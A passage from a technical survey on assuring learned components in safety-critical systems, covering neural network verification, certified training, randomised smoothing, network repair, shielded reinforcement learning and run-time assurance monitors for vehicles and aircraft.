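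The simplest methods need the least computation. Khokhar and colleagues measured the figures for SPROUT, and the other figures follow from how each method works.

| Method | Extra work before use | Work for each output |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Fit one number | One network run and a division |
| Split conformal prediction | Compute and sort the calibration scores | One network run and a comparison |
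| Uncertainty wrapper | Learn and calibrate a tree | One network run, plus measuring the situation features |
| SPROUT | Train the uncertainty measures, and the adjudicator if none is available | About 4 to 5 times the original classification time |
| Ensemble of three | Train three networks | Three network runs |
| Dropout with 20 samples | Train with dropout, unless the supplier already has | Up to 20 network runs |
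| Bayesian network with 20 samples | Train a distribution over the weights | About 20 network runs |
| Evidential network | Train with a special objective | One network run |

A camera that delivers ten images a second allows 100 milliseconds to process each one. If a network takes 30 milliseconds per image, an ensemble of three takes 90 milliseconds without parallel hardware and fits within that limit. Twenty dropout samples would take 600 milliseconds, during which six new images would arrive. Most methods that leave the network unchanged need less computation, but they require labelled data. A wrapper with 50 leaves and 500 cases in each needs 25,000 labelled cases for calibration alone.

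## Proving robustness of a network as it is, or training it to be provable

Failure rates and uncertainty figures describe how often a network is wrong, so they cannot rule out failure on an untested input. A mathematical proof can rule it out for every input in a region. Proving a property this way leaves the weights unchanged, but attempts often fail on ordinary networks, even when the property is true. Developers can change the training to make the proof succeed. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, similarly divide research on robustness into work on better learning procedures and work on verification.

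### Local robustness

A classifier $f$ is locally robust at an input $x_0$ if no input within a distance $\varepsilon$ changes its decision:

$$\lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(x_0).$$

Two measures of distance are common. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, every colour value in an image can change by up to two of its 255 steps, which is hard to see. The $L_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the runway network, which outputs a distance, the engineer would instead require the estimate to stay within a tolerance, such as 20 centimetres.

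An adversarial example is an input within the radius that changes the network's decision. Random noise rarely produces one, but a search that follows the network's gradients often finds one quickly.

Local robustness doesn't make an answer correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that is confidently wrong about an image can be provably wrong about all nearby images too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the network's answer is both correct and proved robust. A proof for small pixel changes doesn't cover fog or glare, which change an image by far more than 2/255.

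### How a verifier treats a fixed network

Most networks in this field use units that output $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. A unit is active when $z$ is positive; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Over a region of network inputs, some units are always active, some are always inactive, and the rest are undecided.

If no unit is undecided, the network is a linear function on that region and a verifier can easily find its lowest and highest outputs. A complete verifier splits each undecided unit into an active case and an inactive case and checks every combination, so it eventually proves the property or finds a counterexample. But 20 undecided units can give about a million combinations, and 100 can give more than $10^{30}$. The problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

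An incomplete verifier computes bounds that certainly contain the true outputs. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives each unit a lowest and a highest value. If the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ have interval centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its weighted sums have

$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The verifier then applies $\max(0,z)$ to both ends of each interval and continues to the next layer. The network is robust if the correct class's score stays above every other score. If the bounds can't show this, the answer is "unknown".

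Branch and bound combines the two approaches. The verifier computes bounds, splits the problem where they are too loose, and computes tighter bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

### A true property that interval bounds cannot prove

Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 1 and 2, two hidden units, $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x)$, and output $y=h_1-h_2$. The units are identical, so the output is always 0.

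Interval bounds put each hidden unit between 1 and 2, so their difference, the output $y$, has bounds $[1-2,\,2-1]=[-1,1]$. If the engineer wants to prove that $y$ is below 0.5, the method returns "unknown" although the property is true. An output of 1 would require $x$ to be 2 for the first unit and 1 for the second, but the intervals don't record that both units share an input.

Splitting the range of $x$ into three equal parts reduces the bounds to $\pm 1/3$, which is enough for a proof. This works for one input, but splitting each of the 3,072 colour values of a small image into three would give $3^{3072}$ parts. An exact method does better here, finding that $y=x-x=0$ because $x$ is positive and both units are therefore active.

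Undecided units make the problem harder. If $x$ lies between −1 and 2, better verifiers use straight lines in $x$ to bound each unit between $\max(0,x)$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}(x+1)$. At $x=0$, these bounds allow each unit any value from 0 to 2/3, so the output bounds are $\pm 2/3$. Splitting the range at $x=0$ gives an output of $0-0$ for negative $x$ and $x-x$ for positive $x$, which proves that the output is 0.

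Whether a proof succeeds therefore depends on both the function a network computes and how its weights compute it. One test problem in a 2026 competition for verifiers is based on this dependence. Its proposers wrote Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### What verifiers can prove today

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on up to 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds, but never splits a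 problem into smaller ones, solved 1,551.

The 94 per cent figure is a poor guide to large perception networks. Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The image network VGG16 has 138 million parameters but appears in only 18 problems, some of which change a single pixel. Another set is about proving that an indoor robot's classifier tolerates camera movement, but the example radius is a hundredth of a millimetre.

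One set, involving a taxiing aircraft, uses a network adapted from earlier research that joins an image generator to an image-based controller. The combined network's four inputs are the sideways position, the heading error, and two numbers that vary the appearance of the scene. A proof can therefore cover a range of positions and appearances instead of pixel changes around one photograph. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so an unfamiliar shadow or worn marking could still cause an error.

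Verifiers also have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. They list none for the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. But the organisers can detect a false proof only if they know the answer or another tool finds a counterexample. Some problems therefore contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that others can check.

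A proof may also fail to hold for the deployed model because of rounding. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the hardware rounds every operation. The organisers don't penalise a counterexample whose output misses the required limit by up to 0.0001, because different software can compute slightly different outputs. An assessor who relies on a proof should leave a margin larger than the difference between the verified network's outputs and the deployed network's.

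### Training until the bound is tight

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool but doesn't provide a proof. At each step, developers search for an altered version of the training image with a high loss, then adjust the weights to reduce that loss. The search can miss the worst alteration, so the adversarial loss is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\max_{\lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x),y_0)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}.$$

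Here $y_0$ is the correct class. Certified training uses the upper bound, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$, which developers calculate by running interval bound propagation on each training image and computing the loss for the worst scores the bounds allow. Minimising this loss changes the weights until the bounds are tight enough to prove that the network is robust on many training images.

Let the small network's output be $y=a h_1-b h_2$, with $a$ and $b$ not negative. For $x$ in $[1,2]$, the interval bounds are $[a-2b,\;2a-b]$, which have width $a+b$, while the true range has width $|a-b|$. Training that penalises wide bounds reduces both weights. At $a=b=0.1$, the output is still always 0, but the bounds are $\pm 0.1$, so the verifier can now prove that $y$ is below 0.5.

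This change does not reduce accuracy because the two units were redundant. In a real network, differences between similar units can carry information, such as the change in brightness at the edge of a runway marking. Penalising the sum of the weights makes the network rely less on these differences, which probably explains part of the loss in accuracy.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare several ways to limit the drop in accuracy that interval training causes. In plain interval training, developers start with the ordinary loss and gradually shift towards an upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR propagates a smaller box inside the permitted region, centred on an adversarial example. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the verified and adversarial losses, $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}+(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$.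 The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a separate verifier has to check the finished network.

A better verifier can also certify many more images. For one MTL-IBP configuration on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, bounds without splitting certified 51 per cent of test images at $L_\infty$ radius 2/255, and complete verification raised this to 63 per cent. A copy that Kaulen and colleagues trained with the same settings classified 69 per cent of images correctly under attack. A network's true robust accuracy lies between the share of images a verifier can certify and the share the network classifies correctly under attack, as *LiST* (2026) also notes.

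### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Another way to make a network provable is to limit how fast its outputs can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $Ld$. For a classifier whose vector of scores $F$ has constant $L$ in the $L_2$ distance, the decision at $x$ can't change within the radius

$$R(x)=\frac{F_{\text{top}}(x)-F_{\text{second}}(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

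The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because a change can lower the top score and raise the second at the same time. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.3 and $L=1$, the radius is $0.6/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.42. Once $L$ is known, the component can calculate the radius for each new camera image by running the network once. A branch-and-bound verifier can take minutes per image, so it is mainly useful before the network enters service.

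Every standard feed-forward network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is often far too high. In the small example, each of the two layers has a constant of $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2, although the output never changes. Over the range from 1 to 2, this gives output bounds of $\pm 1$, the same as the interval method.

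Developers avoid most of this looseness by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the product stays at 1 however many layers there are. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep the matrices orthogonal by making each training update a small rotation. They also replace the usual image filters with shifts of the features, after proving that a single-channel filter with wraparound edges preserves distances only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1.

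Most earlier networks of this type had no more than 32 million parameters. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion, and on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, it raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points at an $L_2$ radius of 1. The constraint still makes it hard to separate similar images with a wide margin, because the network's outputs must change slowly. Developers can partly choose how to balance accuracy against robustness. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses a temperature in the training loss, where a high temperature favours accuracy.

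### What provability costs in accuracy

The table compares results for CIFAR-10 at two $L_\infty$ radii. The MTL-IBP figures come from Ladner and colleagues, and those for SABR and plain interval training come from Kaulen and colleagues. The figures for normal training come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It lists a large, normally trained network with zero accuracy under attack at 8/255, so the network's certified accuracy at that radius must also be zero with any verifier.

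| Training | $L_\infty$ radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| MTL-IBP, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| Plain interval training | 2/255 | 71.4% | 55.5% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Plain interval training | 8/255 | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Normal training | 8/255 | 94.8% | 0% |

At 8/255, the best certified network in the table misclassifies about 43 per cent of unaltered images, compared with 5 per cent for the normal one. Some of this gap comes from the normal network's larger architecture, but most of it probably comes from training the certified network to be provable. Newer methods have improved ordinary accuracy at this radius but have barely changed certified accuracy.

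The wider MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy might be higher than its certified accuracy. At 2/255, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.3 per cent of the test images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent. For the narrower network, the range is 66.0 to 72.6 per cent. An assessor who compared only the certified figures could easily choose the less robust network.

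Kaulen and colleagues also tuned their training settings on the test images, a common but questionable practice. When they repeated the tuning at 2/255 on separate validation images, the results were worse for every method. The published figures are therefore somewhat optimistic for new images, even before the operational profile changes.

Most Lipschitz networks certify $L_2$ radii, so their results need converting to $L_\infty$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 2/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of $(2/255)\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.435$, or about 111/255. A certificate for that $L_2$ radius also covers every $L_\infty$ change of up to 2/255.

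The nearest standard benchmark radius is 108/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports Lipschitz networks with ordinary accuracy a little over 80 per cent and certified accuracy a little over 40 per cent at that radius. By this conversion, interval training is well ahead at 2/255. But the comparison favours interval training, because the $L_2$ certificate also covers changes that the $L_\infty$ certificate doesn't, such as a change of 100 steps to a single colour value. Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves on earlier Lipschitz networks in both ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

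### Randomised smoothing and its radius

Randomised smoothing makes a provable classifier out of almost any network without reading its weights. For each input, the component makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the class with the most votes. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

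where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the winning class has probability $p$, which is more than one half. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the vote can't change within an $L_2$ radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.25\times2.33=0.58$.

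The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$. If the winning class occupies a share $p$ of the cloud, it loses the most votes when its boundary is a plane perpendicular to the movement. That plane lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original centre, so the class keeps more than half the votes until the centre has moved that far.

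The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so the component estimates a lower bound from $n$ votes. If all $n$ agree, the bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is $\delta^{1/n}$, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure test. At 99.9 per cent confidence and $\sigma=0.25$, a thousand unanimous votes give a radius of 0.62, and 100,000 give 0.95. If the network takes 30 milliseconds per run, those votes take 30 seconds and 50 minutes without parallel hardware. The certificate for a given image still has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

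These $L_2$ radii allow less change per value in larger images. A radius of 0.58 allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change at once by 2.7 steps out of 255. If the runway camera's 360 by 200 pixel frames are in colour, they have 216,000 values, and the same radius allows each to change by only a third of a step.

### Why the base network usually needs noise training

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 shifts a typical colour value by dozens of steps, and an ordinary network has probably not been trained on such grainy images. Its votes scatter across the classes, and often none gets a majority, so there is no certificate. Developers therefore usually train the base network on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more detail, which lowers ordinary accuracy.

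The voting step in randomised smoothing leaves the model unchanged, but training the model with noise makes the whole procedure intrusive. Brau and colleagues therefore list smoothing as both a training-time and a test-time method, while noting that it works with any base model as a black box.

A denoiser can replace training the classifier on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues trained a network to remove noise and placed it in front of an existing classifier, so that the classifier received images close to those it was trained on. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues instead used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Without retraining either network, they certified 71 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5.

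Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so it is non-intrusive for the learned model. But the proof applies to the combination of noise, denoiser, classifier and vote, and the original classifier is still as easy to fool when run on its own. The combination can also give different answers from the original classifier on unaltered images, so its failure rate needs a new test, as it does when a system averages random dropout runs.

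The certificate remains valid even if the denoiser is poor. If the denoiser was trained on holiday photographs and blurs worn runway markings, the votes will be less consistent and the certified radius will shrink or disappear. A denoiser can also produce consistent votes for the wrong answer, for example by erasing a faint second line from every noisy copy. The component would then certify a wrong decision as stable, and only testing on labelled runway images would reveal the mistake.

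### Repairing a network after a failed check

When a verifier finds a counterexample, developers can revise the data or the training, as Ashmore and colleagues describe. Provable repair instead edits the weights of the trained network. It requires write access to the network but usually doesn't require the training data.

The calculation is simplest for the last layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations entering that layer and $w$ its weights, with a positive score $w\cdot\phi(x)$ meaning "on the runway" and a negative one "off the runway". For a list of misclassified inputs $x_i$ that should score positive, the developer looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ such that

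$$(w+\Delta)\cdot\phi(x_i)\ge m\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $m$ is a safety margin. These conditions are linear in $\Delta$, so a standard linear-programming solver either finds the smallest repair or shows that none exists in this layer. No repair exists, for example, if two inputs have identical activations but need different answers.

Suppose $w=(1,-1)$ and a misclassified runway image has activations $(1,2)$, so its score is −1. If the margin is 0.5, the repair with the smallest maximum change adds 0.5 to both weights. The new weights $(1.5,-0.5)$ give the image a score of 0.5. But a grass image with activations $(2,5)$, which the network previously classified correctly with a score of −3, now also scores 0.5 and is misclassified.

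The developer can add the grass image to the list, with a required score of −0.5 or lower. The smallest repair then changes the weights to $(3.5,-1.5)$, a change of up to 2.5 per weight instead of 0.5. Both images now get the right answer, but a larger change is likely to affect more images that aren't on the list.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends the method to earlier layers and to whole regions of inputs. Changing an earlier layer can switch later units on or off, which makes the conditions nonlinear. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two sets of weights. The original set determines which units are active, and the repaired set computes the values. A region where no unit switches needs checking only at its corners, because the output is linear within the region. The repaired network has a different architecture from the original, so the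 target hardware's conversion tools may not support it.

The repair is guaranteed only for the listed inputs and regions. Earlier proofs about other images apply to the old weights, so the assessor has to run the verifier again unless someone can show that those proofs still hold for the new weights. The assessor also has to restart the failure-rate test from zero with new inputs, even if the repair changed only two weights.

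## Keeping actions safe, by constrained training or by a monitor and backup

A robustness proof covers a network's outputs for inputs near one example. A car turning left across traffic makes a new decision several times a second, and a poor early decision can leave it with no safe choice later. Developers often train controllers for such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which software called an agent learns by trying actions in a simulator and receiving rewards. To keep its actions safe, they can restrict what the agent may try during training, or leave the trained agent unchanged and add software that overrides it.

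### Computing the acceptable actions

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) presents the method that Asaadi and colleagues called intrusive in 2020. Before training, a model checker calculates which actions are safe enough in each situation. The agent may explore only those actions, and the restriction stays in place after training.

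The calculation needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the car takes action $a$ in state $s$. The engineer states the safety rule $\phi$ in a formal logic, for example "no collision until the car reaches its goal". The model checker then computes $\Pr^{\max}(s,a\models\phi)$, the highest achievable probability of meeting the rule if the car takes action $a$ now and makes the best possible choices afterwards. The acceptable actions are those above a threshold $\lambda$:

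$$\mathrm{Act}(s)=\{\,a \mid \Pr{}^{\max}(s,a\models\phi)>\lambda\,\}.$$

For the collision rule, the model checker starts with a probability of 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else. It then repeats this update until the values settle, with collisions staying at 0:

$$P_{k+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}P_k(s',a').$$

Suppose a pedestrian is standing near the crossing. If the car drives on, it reaches its goal with probability 0.99 and otherwise hits the pedestrian. If it waits, the pedestrian leaves with probability 0.5 at each step, after which driving on succeeds with probability 0.99995. The first update gives 0.99 for driving on and 0 for waiting. The second raises the value of waiting to $0.5\times0.99995+0.5\times0.99\approx0.995$, and later updates bring it to 0.99995. With a threshold of 0.9999, the car may wait but may not drive on.

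During training, the agent usually takes the acceptable action with the highest estimated long-term reward, $Q(s,a)$, and occasionally takes a random acceptable one. If no action is acceptable, it takes the one most likely to meet the rule. The trained policy, meaning the agent's rule for choosing actions, is therefore

$$\pi(s)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_{a\in \mathrm{Act}(s)}Q(s,a) & \text{if } \mathrm{Act}(s)\neq\emptyset,\\ \arg\max_{a}\Pr^{\max}(s,a\models\phi) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

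The method is intrusive because the restriction changes the experience from which the network learns $Q$. Applying the same set of acceptable actions to an agent trained without it would be non-intrusive.

### The intersection study

Bouton and colleagues tested the method on a simulated left turn at an intersection without traffic lights. The car could brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate. The threshold was 0.9999. They compared four policies over 10,000 simulations each. The "safe random" policy chose any acceptable action at random, and the rule-based policy followed handwritten priority rules. The ordinary agent learned with a penalty for collisions, and the constrained agent learned while choosing only from the acceptable actions.

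| Policy | Pedestrian only: collisions, steps | Car only: collisions, steps | Both: collisions, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe random | 0%, 77.1 | 0%, 76.3 | 0%, 87.3 |
| Rule-based | 0.05%, 41.8 | 2.18%, 26.6 | 3.62%, 42.1 |
| Ordinary agent | 0.63%, 22.7 | 0.20%, 14.8 | 0.96%, 22.2 |
| Constrained agent | 0%, 17.2 | 0%, 22.4 | 0%, 28.5 |

The safe random policy never collided either, so the acceptable set kept the car safe and the training mainly made it faster. With both a car and a pedestrian present, the constrained agent needed 28 per cent more time steps than the ordinary one. Bouton and colleagues couldn't remove the ordinary agent's collisions by raising the penalty. At a penalty of 5, the car stayed where it was.

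By the zero-failure formula, 10,000 simulations without a collision show with 95 per cent confidence that the collision rate is at most 0.03 per cent, which is three times the permitted 0.01 per cent. Confirming the permitted rate with the same confidence would take 29,956 collision-free simulations.

The study also doesn't test an ordinary agent with the acceptable set added after training, which would show whether constraining the training was necessary. A follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019), comes closer by putting the model checker around the handwritten rules. In the busiest scenario, the rule-based policies took about twice as long as the learned ones. But the rules were already slow without the model checker, so this doesn't show how much performance an ordinary agent would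 lose if the checker were added after training.

### What the guarantee rests on

Bouton and colleagues write that the final policy meets the safety rule with the chosen probability, but their definition of an acceptable action doesn't ensure this. It assumes that the car makes the safest possible choices after the current action, whereas the agent chooses whichever acceptable action earns the most reward. Suppose that edging forward carries a collision risk of 0.00009 and that the car could avoid all risk afterwards. The action scores 0.99991 and is acceptable. If the agent edges forward at each of 28 steps, the total risk is about 0.25 per cent, 25 times the permitted level. A rate that high is very unlikely in this study, since it would have caused about 25 collisions in the simulations, but the method doesn't rule it out in general.

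The guarantee also depends on the environment model, which Bouton and colleagues stress must be conservative for the result to hold on real roads. Their simulated pedestrian moves at 0, 1 or 2 metres per second, so the model does not cover a running child. They also assume that the car knows which route the other driver will take. The simulator apparently follows the same assumptions as the model checker, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence that those assumptions are realistic.

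The model checker works on a grid with steps of 2 metres and, for vehicles, 2 metres per second. Between grid points, the car uses a weighted average of the neighbouring values. Bouton and colleagues suggest compensating for the resulting error with a stricter threshold. However, a threshold of 0.9999 can be raised by less than 0.0001 if it is to stay below 1, so no stricter threshold can compensate if the averaging can overstate the probability by 0.001.

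The grid also grows quickly, with 204 states for the car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. The 2019 intersection study avoided this joint problem by computing one set of acceptable actions for the other car and another for the pedestrian, and allowing only actions in both sets. Such an action can still be unsafe, because the car may next need to accelerate to avoid the other car but brake to avoid the pedestrian. The follow-up solved the joint problem for one other car and one pedestrian. With more road users, it evaluates each such pair separately and uses the lowest probability, so conflicts between pairs remain possible.

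The follow-up also added sensor noise and hidden road users, but its model checker still assumes that the car knows everyone's exact position and speed. Five recurrent neural networks estimate these from the noisy observations. The system's safety therefore partly depends on these networks, which the model checker's guarantee doesn't cover.

### Adding a filter after training

A shield, or safety filter, is software that blocks or corrects an agent's unsafe actions. Adding one to a trained agent leaves its weights unchanged, but the agent then encounters interventions that did not occur during training.

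One common filter uses a control barrier function $h$, which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter picks the action closest to the agent's choice that satisfies

$$\dot h+\alpha(h)\ge0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. For a robot hand moving straight towards an obstacle, $h$ can be the remaining distance. If $\alpha(h)=2h$ per second and the hand is 10 centimetres away, the filter limits its speed to 20 centimetres per second. The limit shrinks as the hand gets closer, so the hand never reaches the obstacle. But if the agent only knows the direct route, the hand can end up almost motionless in front of the obstacle, or in a position that never occurred in training.

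Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this effect on a real robot arm. They used two models that turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements, and placed an obstacle on the direct path to the goal. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without a filter and in none with it, but with the filter it often failed to finish the task. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm completed the task, whether or not it collided.

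| Model and task | No filter | Filter added | Filter, after training on varied paths | Filter, after training on ways around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, closing a drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, closing a drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The loss varied a lot between models, and 20 runs are too few to distinguish the GR00T sponge results with the filter from those without it. The improvement came from training on demonstrations that reached the goal by different paths, while keeping the total number of demonstrations the same. This approach is intrusive, but the developers don't need to run the filter during training or know which filter a customer will use.

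The filter was still necessary after the varied training. With the filter off, the π0.5 models trained in these two ways avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80 and 65 per cent of runs with familiar obstacles, but in only 50 and 35 per cent with unfamiliar ones.

### Using the shield during training

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared training agents with a shield to adding the shield after training, on five simulated tasks that included a car following another and an industrial oil pump. Agents trained with the shield generally performed better. In the car-following task, their average cost was 6,912, compared with 11,371 for agents shielded afterwards. Choosing the lowest-cost correction when several were safe reduced the average for agents shielded afterwards only to 10,768.

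The shield can itself be wrong. The method divides the possible states into small cells and simulates each action from a few points in each cell. It then repeatedly discards cells from which every action could lead outside the remaining cells. If the simulations miss a dangerous transition, the shield permits it. In a ball-bouncing task, tests found an unsafe run with two sample points per dimension and none with four. A rigorous calculation on a finer grid took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for the sampling method.

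*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) found a much smaller benefit for a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The filter looks 20 steps ahead and checks that the drone can still reach a region where a simple controller can keep it safe. The maximum score was 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200.2 | 222.1 |
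| Penalty of 0.1 for violating limits | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter on, penalty weight of 1 for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter on, penalty weight of 10 for corrections | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Training with the filter raised the score by 7 per cent over ordinary training, but by only 2 per cent over training with a simple penalty. The standard deviation of each filtered score was at least about 14, so the 2 per cent gain is hard to distinguish from chance. On a real drone, the corresponding gains were 20 and 1.4 per cent. With the filter, the simulated drone violated its limits in 0.22 per cent of training steps instead of 83 per cent, which is an advantage if training takes place on physical equipment.

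The real flights also show how a filter's guarantee can weaken. The filter needs an upper limit on the difference between the drone's predicted and actual movement. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured differences as large as 0.127, but they treated the extreme values as outliers and set the limit at 0.052.

An agent can become dependent on its filter, as the score of 31.2 shows. A larger penalty for corrections removed this dependence from the drone's score, but the drone still violated its limits without the filter. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent that learned a snake game without a shield outperformed all the shield-trained agents once the shield was off, including some that had been penalised 100 points for every blocked action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), by contrast, agents whose shield was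 phased out during training performed much as if they still had it. *SAFTER* (2026) also reports strong navigation by agents trained with a filter and then run without it.

These results matter less if the filter always stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the filter it trained with, so the policy has already learned to avoid unnecessary overrides. An engineer who adds a filter to a supplier's finished agent could lose anywhere from a few per cent of its performance to nearly all of it, and has to measure the loss on the actual task.

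### Run-time assurance

A run-time assurance system can take control away from the learned component. The NASA report *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) describes the parts of such a system. One function checks that the monitor and the backup receive valid inputs. The monitor watches for signs that the learned component could cause a safety violation. If it finds any, a switch disconnects the component and connects the trusted backup, which may do less than the original. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on military aircraft applies the same approach to a human pilot. It warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond.

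The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Braking takes $10^2/(2\times4)=12.5$ metres. If detection and switching take half a second, the car covers another 5 metres, so the monitor must start to react at least 17.5 metres before the obstacle. If it starts to react at 15 metres, the car will hit the obstacle even though the monitor detected the danger correctly.

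Several of NASA's preliminary recommendations are particularly relevant to learned components:

- Conditions that make the component fail must not disable the monitor or the backup. If glare blinds the camera that guides the aircraft, a monitor that uses the same camera may fail as well.
- Engineers must verify that the backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor may call on it, and that it covers all foreseeable operating conditions.
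- The monitor needs a level of assurance that matches the worst consequence it is meant to prevent.
- Switching must not make the system unstable, for example by passing control back and forth between component and backup.

On its own, Bouton and colleagues' fallback would not meet the recommendation about the backup. When no action is acceptable, it takes the best one available, even if that gives the car only a 60 per cent chance of avoiding a collision.

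The aviation standard for this architecture is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, writing during the revision, gave it a title restricted to unmanned aircraft. The 2021 title drops that restriction. ASTM intends the standard for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including commercial off-the-shelf ones. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which establishes during development that a function is safe.

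Brat and Pai disagree with this. They argue that adding run-time assurance doesn't remove the obligation to assure the component itself, because the assessor has to show that the whole system is safe and the parts may interact in unexpected ways. They note that the standard includes a warning against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor component. The component's error rate also matters because, if a monitor misses a fixed share of errors, a component that errs ten times as often leaves ten times as many undetected.

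### Unfamiliar inputs as a trigger

Some monitors check a physical quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle. When no independent measurement is available, the monitor can instead use an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how much each input differs from the training data, and hand control to the backup when the score is too high. The score might be the distance between the network's activations for the input and its activations for the nearest training images, or the error of a second network that tries to reconstruct the input.

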